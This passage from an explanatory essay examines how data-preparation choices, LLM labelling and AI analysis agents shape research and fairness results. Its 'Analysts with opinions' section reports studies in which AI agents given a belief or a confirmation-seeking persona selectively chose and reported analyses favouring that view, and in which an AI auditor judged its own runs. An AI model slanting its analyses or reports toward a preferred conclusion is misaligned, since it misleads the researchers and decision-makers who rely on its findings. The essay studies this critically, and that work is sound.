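These experiments also didn't test finished models under new category definitions. Recht and colleagues tested finished models but kept ImageNet's categories, while Salaudeen and Hardt changed the categories but retrained every model on the new ones. Changing the definitions for finished models matters in practice. Relabelling the pickups in a test set, for example, could reverse the order of two models that have learned different definitions of "truck". Merging categories can also change a score, as it did for the Mars terrain model.

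The preparation also affects what a model learns. Developers often train a model on one large dataset and then adapt it to another task. When Salaudeen and Hardt did this, models first trained on ImageNet did notably better than those first trained on ImageNot. Checking the labels may therefore be worth the money for a team that wants to use the model, even if it adds little for one that only wants to rank model designs.

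### Two hundred and forty-three versions

Rebuilding a dataset is slow and tests only a few choices at a time. A multiverse analysis tests many at once by running the same study under every reasonable combination of preparation and analysis choices. The psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, after researchers had failed to reproduce many published findings in psychology.

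If a team has five choices to make and three options for each, it can run its study in 243 versions (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). A sixth choice with three options raises this to 729. A published paper usually reports one main version, sometimes with a few others as a check.

Some choices, such as which random sample to use, are easy to overlook. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) revisits an earlier study that used language technology to classify sentences. That study collected 44,905 sentences and drew a random sample of 15,000 for analysis. Another sample would have been just as reasonable, so the multiverse analysis varies the sampling as well as the text preparation, the choice of model and the statistics, which gives 960 combinations.

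A wide spread of results shows that a finding is fragile but not which choice is responsible. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose comparing versions that differ in a single choice and averaging the differences. Suppose a bank can either drop records with missing incomes or fill in the gaps, and can use model A or model B. It then refuses the following shares of applicants:

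| | Drop the records | Fill in the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 16% |
| Model B | 11% | 15% |

The treatment of missing incomes changes the result by six points with model A and four with model B, an average of five. The choice of model changes it by one point under either treatment, so in this example the preparation choice has five times the average effect of the model choice. Rewolinski and colleagues also suggest looking at the largest difference, because a choice that makes little difference in most combinations may make a large one in a few.

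Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied multiverse analysis to fairness. They used US census data to predict which low-income people under 65 had public health insurance. They varied nine choices, such as whether to include race as a predictor, whether to group ages into bands, which of four types of model to train, and how high a model's output had to be before it counted as a "yes". They ran all 61,440 combinations.

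Their measure of unfairness compares two error rates across racial groups. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of the insured people in one group as insured and 60% in another, a gap of 0.20. It also wrongly labels 10% of the uninsured people in the first group as insured and 15% in the second, a gap of 0.05. The measure takes the larger gap, so the model scores 0.20. A score of 0 means that the error rates are equal across groups, and 1 is the worst possible score.

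The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and were only weakly related to how accurate the models were. Simson and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation each choice explained:

| Choice | Share of the variation in unfairness |
|---|---|
| How to split the data into training and test parts | 37.5% |
| The split and the cut-off in combination | 31.3% |
| The cut-off for a "yes" | 8.1% |
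| Any other single choice or combination | Less than 1% each |

The split is part of data preparation, though few engineers would think of it as a decision about fairness. A team can divide people at random, or it can keep the same proportion of insured people, of each racial group, or of both in the two parts. The cut-off is applied after the model has run, so the second row of the table involves both data preparation and the use of the model. Familiar cleaning steps, such as grouping ages or incomes into bands, made very little difference on their own, as did the type of model. For those choices, in this dataset, the claim that choices don't affect results was nearly true.

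Very small groups probably explain part of the range from 0 to 1. In these runs the measure was the largest gap between any two racial groups, and the smallest group made up about one person in 10,000. If the test data includes only one insured person from such a group, the model recognises either 0% or 100% of the group's insured people, so a single prediction can make the score jump. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five different random splits and got similar results, so the pattern is stable, but it may reflect how the measure works more than how most people would fare.

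They also tested each model in 28 ways without changing the model itself. They compared every racial group separately or combined all the minorities into one group. In some tests, they left out certain groups or included only people from one area, such as Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest unfairness scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical spread of scores got 0.64 on the standard test and a perfect 0 on another.

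Some of these tests are hard to defend, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out. But combining minorities is a common simplification, and it can hide poor treatment of one group behind better treatment of another. A company that wanted to pass an audit could try several tests and report the best score without changing the labels, the model or its predictions. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking".

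### Many teams, one dataset

A multiverse analysis gives the same weight to every combination of choices, including ones hardly anybody would use. It also covers only the choices its designers thought of. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving one dataset and one question to many teams and letting each team work as it normally would.

Such studies take months or years to organise, which is one reason some researchers now use AI systems as the analysts. In one of the best-known studies with human analysts, 73 teams investigated the same question about immigration and social policy. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) notes that their estimates varied substantially. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that most of the variation came from combinations of decisions rather than from any one decision.

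In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 from across these fields, to address the possible objection that organisers pick unusually ambiguous questions. They took one claim from each study and gave the original data to at least five analysts, who used their own judgement about how to test the claim. In all, 457 analysts reported 504 new analyses.

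For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion. For 80, more than half did. Of the individual analyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

Unanimity also becomes less likely with more analysts. If each analyst had a 74% chance of agreeing, independently of the claim, all five would agree only about 22% of the time. The actual figure was higher because some claims held up under almost any analysis, while others depended heavily on who analyzed the data. Claims from experiments held up more often than those from observational studies, perhaps because an experiment leaves fewer choices about what to compare.

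Aczel and colleagues converted the results, where they could, into a common unit, the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation. About 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original. If the studies had measured adult height, with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, that margin would have been about a third of a centimetre. With a margin four times as wide, 57% of the estimates matched.

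A lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original result. The press release *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, plainly exaggerates when it calls the analysts' conclusions "completely different" from the original ones. It also quotes Aczel's more careful statement that the results show a single analysis often understates the uncertainty but don't call the credibility of earlier research into question.

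The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from data preparation and how much from statistics, because the analysts made both kinds of choice together. They also began with data that others had already collected and coded, so if the original researchers had sorted interview answers into categories, for instance, all the analysts may have inherited those categories. In that respect the study probably understates the effect of preparation. The figures could also be off in either direction because the analysts had the original paper and may have followed its approach, or because they may have enjoyed finding something different.

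Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, came closer to separating the two. They asked 146 teams of researchers how a US programme for people who had arrived in the country illegally as children affected their chances of working full-time. Every team answered the question three times, with less freedom each time:

| Round | What the organisers fixed | Spread of estimated effects | Spread of sample sizes |
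|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the source of the data | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 people |
| 2 | Also which people to compare | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 people |
| 3 | Also the cleaning, by supplying a finished dataset | 2.4 percentage points | Effectively zero |

The spread here is the interquartile range, the distance between the estimates a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. A spread of 3.1 points could mean, for example, that the middle half of the teams put the effect between 1 and 4.1 points. This measure ignores extreme answers, and the first round had some large ones.

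The sample sizes in the second round show most clearly how much cleaning can vary. By then the organisers had specified who belonged in each group, so every team should have ended up with the same people. But a quarter of the teams had at least 29,144 more people in their samples than another quarter. Some teams hadn't followed the instructions fully, which was also the main reason the estimates spread out between the first and second rounds.

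The only new restriction in the third round was that teams had to use the finished dataset, and the spread of the estimates fell by 40% from the second round. Huntington-Klein and colleagues conclude that data cleaning is a major source of variation. The evidence is only suggestive, because the fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant and the spread was only 23% narrower than in the first round. The finished dataset also marked who belonged in which group, so it removed differences caused by teams ignoring the design as well as differences in data cleaning. The 2.4-point spread that remained in the third round must have come mostly from statistical choices, since every team used the same data.

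The third round made the teams more consistent in the same way that Ali's meetings did for the annotators in Sofia. The organisers had decided how to handle missing answers and recode people's characteristics, and had told the teams not to clean the data any further. If the organisers had misread one of the survey's codes, all 146 teams would have worked with the same mistake, and their estimates could still have moved closer together.

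## Does handing the work to AI remove the judgement?

The 146 teams that studied the immigration programme became more consistent once the organisers had cleaned the data for all of them. A language model can do similar work for any project at little cost. Researchers and companies now use such models to label comments, choose web pages for training other models, and clean and analyse tables. A model receives the same written instructions for the first comment and the millionth, and it doesn't get tired. This has revived the hope of preparing data by rule, without anyone's discretion.

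### What a labelling model leaves open

To label comments with a language model, a researcher writes a prompt that describes the categories, adds a comment and sends both to the model. The model returns a few words, which a short script turns into a label. The researcher has to choose the model, the categories, the wording of the prompt and whether to include examples. A setting called temperature controls how often the model produces a less probable word. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) points out that some settings have default values that researchers may not know about. The script also involves choices. If it searches the answer for "offensive", it will also match "inoffensive".

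Written instructions also leave out much of what annotators know. New annotators usually practise on sample texts until a supervisor is satisfied with their labels. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, looked at what a model misses without this training. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mark disease names in medical abstracts. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found. GPT-4o scored 0.36 with a short prompt and 0.46 with the guidelines written for the original annotators. It scored 0.58 after a person revised the guidelines in response to its mistakes.

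Some of these mistakes were disagreements about meaning. The original annotators counted "tumour" as a disease because the medical vocabulary they used lists it as one. GPT-4o often left it unmarked, and a tumour can reasonably be considered a symptom. "Adenomatous polyposis coli" can refer to a disease or a gene, and Kim and colleagues think that experts labelling the same abstracts today would probably treat it as a gene. Revising the guidelines brought the model's labels closer to the original annotators' decisions, which somebody first had to put into words.

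A low score can therefore reflect the task as well as the model. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by giving the model's instructions to two people who had no part in writing the reference answers. If these people miss the reference answer by one step on a rating scale 15% of the time, and the model does so 20% of the time, the method attributes 15/(15 + 20), or 43%, of the model's one-step errors to the task. The comparison is sensible, but the formula is hard to justify. If the people and the model each missed by one step 20% of the time, the method would still attribute half of these errors to the model, even though the model had done no worse than the people.

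### Ninety ways to get a result

Baumann and colleagues measured how much a researcher's choices affect a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. Then they tested each of 2,361 hypotheses once with the human labels and once with each set of machine labels. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

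Very accurate labels can still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 sentences in each party's manifesto are right-wing. A model labels all of these correctly, but it also labels some neutral sentences about tax as right-wing, 60 from one party and 10 from the other. With 70 mistakes in 2,000 sentences, it is 96.5% accurate. But it counts 360 right-wing sentences for one party and 310 for the other. Under a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time, so a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would wrongly conclude that the parties differ.

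A researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by trying different models and prompts:

| What the researcher wants to show | Share of cases in which some combination of model and prompt shows it |
|---|---|
| An effect where the human labels show none | 94.4% |
| No effect where the human labels show one | 98.1% |
| The reverse of the effect in the human labels | 68.3% |

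The first figure is less surprising than it looks, because eighteen models and five prompts give 90 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one would be 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a determined researcher can make many of them, and readers of the finished paper would see only one.

Honest researchers who picked a configuration at random also reached a wrong conclusion 31% of the time with the largest models and 50% with the smallest. Baumann and colleagues calculate these figures by averaging the risk for hypotheses with a real effect and those without one. On that measure, guessing would be wrong about 62% of the time. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models classifying ideology. Better models had a lower risk, but the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation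 that Baumann and colleagues could account for. Careful wording therefore gives little protection on average, although a change of wording can flip a particular result that is close to the threshold.

These figures may be too high or too low. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and current ones should make fewer mistakes. A result also counts as an error if it just passes the threshold with human labels and just misses it with machine labels, though a second team of people might have shifted it as much. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which made the task easier. They also found that 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers simply mixed human and machine labels. However, such a small sample misses many real effects, and even 1,000 human labels left an overall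 risk of about 20%.

### When the model is the better judge

People aren't always the better annotators. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) asked 24 linguistics students to label sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or evaluated a thing. The students often disagreed with one another. The language models agreed best with an experienced linguist, and their score reached 0.77 after further training on examples. The result shows that a team could use models to extend one expert's reading to far more sentences than the expert could label. That reading may not be the correct one, since the reference labels came from one person and none of the students was a native speaker of English.

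*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a bolder argument. Suppose a website wants to know what share of women would find a comment toxic. It can ask several women for their own opinions, or ask a person or a model to estimate the share. Either way, it is estimating a number that nobody can observe directly, so the best method is the one with the smallest error.

If the true share is p, asking k randomly chosen women gives an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k. With p at 30%, the typical error is about 46 percentage points for one woman, 20 for five and 14 for ten. A model that answers "45%" every time is off by 15 points, so it is more accurate than asking five women but less accurate than asking ten. Asking the model ten times doesn't help, because repetition reduces random variation but not a consistent bias.

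Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, using ratings from at least 50 members of each group, such as women, who gave their own reactions. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as three to five of these direct ratings. It was more accurate than one person's estimate of how the group would respond, even when that person was a member. People tended to underestimate how many members would be offended. Letting a model reason at length before answering could make its estimates less accurate, apparently because it began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react.

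Many projects use only three to five annotators, so this is a serious case for using a model. But the researchers needed 50 people per group to measure the model's accuracy, and a team working with a different group or language can't assume the same accuracy. The researchers expect models to do worse for rare or narrowly defined groups, and accept that people must take part when legitimacy depends on their participation. In Coyne's terms, a model can provide evidence of what women think of a comment, but it can't give women authority over whether the comment stays up. Someone also has to decide that women are the group to ask about.

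### From labelling to checking

Many projects compromise by letting a model suggest labels and having people check them. Munir and colleagues describe a broad shift towards this arrangement, and note that once a dataset has millions of machine-made examples, people can check only a sample. Even when a person checks a label, the model's suggestion influences what they decide.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and excerpts from community conversations, mostly about Covid vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a model. For the New York excerpts, the majority of unaided annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81% to 87% among those who saw the suggestions, depending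 on how they appeared on the screen. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce their influence.

The suggestions changed which motives the annotators found among New Yorkers. Without suggestions, they found "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated. With suggestions, they found it in 19, which tied it for second most common. A health department that relied on the second set of labels might spend its money on publishing statistics.

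GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look better. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. Agreement rose too, with all five annotators choosing 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Someone who takes agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the labels had improved, as with Ali's meetings in Sofia.

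They may really have improved, if the model pointed out themes that people had missed. The experiment can't show whether they did, because the themes are open to interpretation and the majority view among annotators working without suggestions isn't necessarily right. Annotators with suggestions took longer per excerpt, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions, and came away more confident.

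In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports, a task with correct answers. The figures were presented as AI suggestions, but the researchers controlled which ones were wrong. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any error they spotted. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so a company could change its labels by hiring different checkers, even for a task as factual as copying a number from a table.

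One safeguard is to have people label the data before they see the model's labels, as annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say in several languages. Comparing the labels afterwards was still useful. For instance, the model linked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to a vegetarian speaker, a connection people had missed. But annotators still have to label everything themselves, and teams usually want a model to save them that work.

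### Whose writing counts as good?

Companies that train language models start with billions of web pages and discard most of them. Google's C4 team used a list of banned words. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a "quality" classifier, which Brown and colleagues (2020) describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Collect text that is presumably good. OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended.
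2. Collect ordinary web pages for contrast. Nobody reads them to check whether they are bad.
3. Train a simple model to tell the two collections apart by their words. It gives any new page a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the page resembles the first collection.
4. Keep nearly all the pages with top scores and a random few of the others.

Under OpenAI's rule, a page with score s had a (2 − s)⁻⁹ chance of staying in. This is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 19% for 0.8 and 0.2% for 0. Small differences in score therefore matter a great deal. If one town's newspaper typically scores 0.9 and another's 0.8, the share of pages that stay in the training data will be more than twice as high for the first newspaper.

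The team picks a collection of text, and "quality" then means resemblance to it, so nobody has to define good writing. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and ran it on articles from high-school newspapers across the United States. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores didn't follow other reasonable measures of quality, such as a news source's factual reliability or whether a book had won a prize. The people who built the filter hadn't set out to favour these schools, but the preference followed from their choice of Wikipedia and Reddit.

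More recent filters have more explicit criteria. To build FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset presented in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), the team had Llama 3 rate several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier on these ratings, ran it on the whole collection and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which removed about nine-tenths of the text. The team wrote its own judgement about which knowledge was worth having into the prompt, which told Llama 3 to focus on what schoolchildren learn because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

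Another approach, used in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), is to try several filters and keep the one that produces the best model. The winning classifier was trained to recognise good text using instructions and answers, largely written by AI, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The team kept the top 10% of pages. This filter is easier to defend than choosing Wikipedia on instinct, because it demonstrably improves the model on particular tests, most of them questions with short correct answers. But training on diaries or jokes may do little for those scores and still matter to somebody who wants help with a story.

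Both of these datasets are from 2024, and leading companies publish little about their own filters, so it isn't clear how student newspapers would fare today. Image filters have had similar effects. Munir and colleagues cite research in which automatic filtering removed images of LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than images of others.

### The same instructions, ten times

A model asked twice to clean and analyse the same table may write different code each time, even though any given piece of code runs the same way every time. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models the records of government appointments in a Canadian province. The models had to combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate rates for each department and fit a trend. The researchers ran each combination of model, temperature and prompting method ten times, for 480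 attempts in all.

The results differed even at a temperature of zero, where a model is supposed to produce the most probable word each time. The estimated trend varied in size and sometimes in direction. The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace largely to data preparation: how the code sorted the records, how it handled missing values and which records it included. For example, the instructions didn't specify how to order appointments with the same date. Suppose somebody has two appointments dated the same day, one in health and one in education. The code treats whichever record it sorts first as the original appointment and the other as the reappointment, so the order determines which department's rate goes up.

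Most runs nevertheless matched a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant trend, and only a few would have led someone to announce one. The study covers a single task. A longer prompt could have specified how to handle ties, but its writer would have had to think of ties beforehand.

### Analysts with opinions

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, researchers also varied the model and the way they described the job. They used AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it, examines the output and continues until it has a report. The agents investigated three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The researchers used four models and five prompts, or "personas". One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, and two told the agent to look for supporting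 results, the last of them quite openly.

An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of 4,946 runs. On a question about television news and political opinions, the accepted estimates ranged from negative to positive. Agents with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than those with the most sceptical one, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the question. The audit narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts and had the fewest of its own runs rejected. It may have been the best analyst, but that explanation would be more credible if a different system had done the audit.

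Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a stronger effect from opinions alone. They gave agents a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides' estimates differed by 0.020 on average, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views on immigration. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.008.

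The number of attempts probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the first round, Miao and colleagues found almost no gap between the two sides. The gap grew as the agents saw results and chose what to try next, and again when they picked an analysis to report. One pair of agents saw practically the same negative result. The agent with the anti-immigration persona reported it as a finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. A statistician with no opinion on immigration could reasonably have done either.

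Choosing a different column in the data could be enough to change the result. Analyses that measured immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used arrivals more often. Reviewers could hardly object to either measure, and 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40 reports, 78% were passed by a majority of human experts.

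### What the agents write down

Miao and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because human researchers rarely record the analyses they tried and abandoned, while an agent can log all of them, with reasons, for about $1.68 per hundred. The team collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, and used them to judge how unusual any one result is. To calculate their "m-value", they take the share of analyses with results at or below the reported one and the share at or above it, and double the smaller share. If 66 of the 4,392 gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 66/4,392, or 0.03. A reader would then know that few of the alternative analyses supported so strong a claim, which a conventional significance test can't show.

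When Miao and colleagues applied this to the human researchers' analyses, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5%. They take an excess like this as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had never tried, so an analysis can also look extreme because its author knew something about welfare surveys that the agents' code didn't reflect.

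Somebody also has to recognise the decisions in a log. For *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) extracted the decisions from the code of 204 of the football analyses and of 19 human teams. The original researchers had sorted the agents' decisions using a fixed list, and a third of the 1,120 items didn't fit it. The written reports revealed only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. By a separate count, 7 to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but nowhere in the report.

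So the agents left a somewhat better record than people did, and a much better one where people had kept no code. 12 of the 31 human teams left no script that Balaji and colleagues could use. Neither record covers how the dataset was made. The agents received the players' skin tones as finished ratings, so no log of their work could show how the people who rated the photographs had understood the scale.

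### One model's habits

A log of data-cleaning choices is most informative when the choices differ. If 100 teams clean the same survey by hand, and each team's choices push the estimate up or down by about four points at random, the average of their estimates will be off by about 0.4 points. If they all use one model that consistently adds four points, the average will be off by four, and the teams' agreement will make it look reliable. Munir and colleagues call the general danger an "algorithmic monoculture".

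The evidence is mixed on how similar models are. The agents often reached different conclusions, partly because they used different models. But in labelling, Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other (0.62) than either did with unaided people (0.47 and 0.44). When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection of analyses with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's, the m-values were in nearly the same order. They conclude that the values reflect the question and the data rather than the model. However, the order could also be similar because both models had learned the same habits from the same textbooks.

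Cui and Alexander recommend repeating an analysis with models from at least two companies. This would expose a tendency peculiar to one company's models. To find a tendency that the models share, a team would still need some people to prepare the data independently, before seeing what the models did.

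## Can any preparation of data be neutral?

People who prepare data without seeing what the models did will bring their own habits, so comparing their work with the models' won't produce a dataset free of anyone's choices. Defenders of neutrality can admit that every dataset depends on choices and still argue that some ways of preparing data are neutral in a sense that matters.

### Thermometers and rulers

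A thermometer also depends on choices, since its maker could have picked a different liquid, tube or scale. It can still show the right temperature, and nobody would call it biased just because it contains mercury instead of alcohol. By the same reasoning, a dataset isn't biased just because its makers had to choose categories.

This defence relies on the difference between contingent and arbitrary choices. A choice is contingent if someone could have made it differently, and arbitrary if they had no good reason for it. Mercury is a contingent choice for a thermometer but not an arbitrary one, since it stays liquid at most temperatures people want to measure. Högberg and colleagues overlook this difference when they describe making a ground truth as "creative, interpretative, contingent, and therefore subjective". Contingency alone doesn't make a result subjective, since an alcohol thermometer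 would still agree with a mercury one on most days.

They would disagree on some days. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, mentions that a mercury column is a reliable sign of temperature only within a certain range, and that people use alcohol thermometers below that range and gas thermometers above it. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so people at a Siberian weather station have a good reason to choose a different thermometer from one used in a kitchen.

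Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, show that even measuring height requires judgment. Somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and whether standing height is the right measure for a person who uses a wheelchair. An architect planning a doorway has reason to include shoes and a doctor has reason to leave them out, and neither measurement is biased.

Many of the things that models predict are harder to measure than height because nobody can observe them directly. Social scientists call such things constructs. A person's socioeconomic status, for example, is their social and economic position relative to others, and researchers have to infer it from things like income. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and most of the examples in the table are theirs:

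| Aspect | What to ask | Income as a measure of socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly: a chief executive scores higher than a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover what is relevant, and only that? | Partly: a wealthy artist with a low income scores too low |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that are known to work? | Somewhat: fuller measures also include wealth and education |
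| Discriminant validity | Does it reflect something else by mistake? | It would if the scores matched people's gender perfectly |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that aren't part of it? | Probably: for example, what high and low earners buy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support established findings? | Mostly: but wealthy students often combine low incomes with good health |
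| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A grant for people on low incomes could go to those students |

Income does well on some of these and badly on others, so a sociologist comparing whole cities might accept it while a university awarding grants should not. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is "always a matter of degree". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine the use of language models to judge other models' answers.

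The comparison with thermometers works best when people agree on what they are measuring. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A better instrument can't settle this disagreement, because it is about values. The same seems true of disagreements about whether a joke is offensive.

The tests can also give false reassurance. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but that agreement would not show that the scores are accurate, because all of these programs miss crimes that lead to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people.

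### Rules against whims

By early 1981, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had assessed the dangers of formaldehyde and prepared a recommendation for the agency's head to sign. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1988) recounts that after the Reagan administration took office, the agency's new leadership didn't sign it, and new staff reassessed the data. They deleted the highest risk estimates, played down the rat studies that had found harm and emphasised human studies that hadn't found any.

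A rule that fixed in advance which studies to include and how to weigh them would have made this harder. That is the best argument for procedural neutrality, which means treating every case by the same procedure. People who distrust an official or an expert have good reason to want a rule, even if they don't believe the rule is free of human judgment.

But a rule that is applied to everyone in the same way can still harm some of them. Jacobs and Wallach describe a fault that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system added up the wages a claimant received during a one-month period that began when they applied. If someone earning £1,000 a month was paid on 30 March and 29 April, both payments could fall in one period, and the system would treat them as earning £2,000 a month and reduce their benefit. No official was biased against these claimants, but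 an official looking at the payslips would have noticed the mistake. The developers could have caught it by checking whether the measured income stayed the same when the period began on a different day.

American school districts have rated teachers with formulas based on changes in pupils' test scores. A formula can protect a teacher from a principal who dislikes them, but it also has risks. Tim Clifford, an experienced teacher in New York, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.

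Under European law, a uniform rule can discriminate. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that the law treats as discriminatory any "apparently neutral" practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Suppose an employer pays every new recruit 10% more than their last salary. A man who earned €50,000 gets €55,000, and a woman who earned €45,000 for similar work gets €49,500. The same rule has widened the gap between them from €5,000 to €5,500.

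Replacing rules with judgement isn't a complete answer either. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a policy that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented. It later accepted a similar policy that let employers consider reasons specific to an individual man. Weerts and colleagues report the criticism that such individual assessments leave room for arbitrariness and prejudice, which rules were meant to prevent.

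Whoever writes a rule keeps a good deal of discretion. A rule can still be an improvement, because opponents can challenge one published rule more easily than a thousand private decisions. Much depends on what the writers knew when they wrote it and whether they can change it later. The new EPA staff revised the formaldehyde data when they could already see the risk estimates. A city could instead define "truck" before calculating how much each definition would raise in charges, and require officials to give public reasons for any change. A client who can change the categories by email without having to explain why has as much discretion as before, even if the annotators follow instructions faithfully.

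### More data and better experts

Högberg and colleagues accept that more data might help models work in more settings, but they think an element of choice would remain, as the Mars craters illustrated. Some people are more optimistic and expect larger datasets or better annotators to eventually solve the problem of biased data.

The mathematics of measuring height shows what more data can fix. Jacobs and Wallach write each measurement as the true height plus an error:

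measured height = true height + error

If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the average of repeated measurements tends to get closer to the truth as more are taken. With a typical error of 1 centimetre, the average of 100 measurements will typically be off by 0.1 centimetres. But if the first 2 centimetres of the ruler have broken off and nobody notices, every measurement will be about 2 centimetres too high, and so will their average.

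Data that people supply about themselves can have the same problem. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by larger amounts. A researcher who collects a million profiles instead of a thousand will get a more precise estimate of the height difference between men and women, but it will still be too large.

Replacing crowdworkers with experts helps with a different kind of error. Högberg and colleagues describe two idealised pictures of the expert, one as an oracle who is always right and the other as a sensor that records facts without interpreting them. They reject both because medical experts disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings.

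This reply is only partly convincing. When two radiologists disagree about whether a tumour is malignant, a biopsy may show that one of them was wrong. Their disagreement is evidence that experts make mistakes, not that they construct the answer, and better experts would presumably make fewer. The reply is stronger when experts disagree about where one category ends and another begins, because there may be no test that could settle the question.

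### Three readings of the same slides

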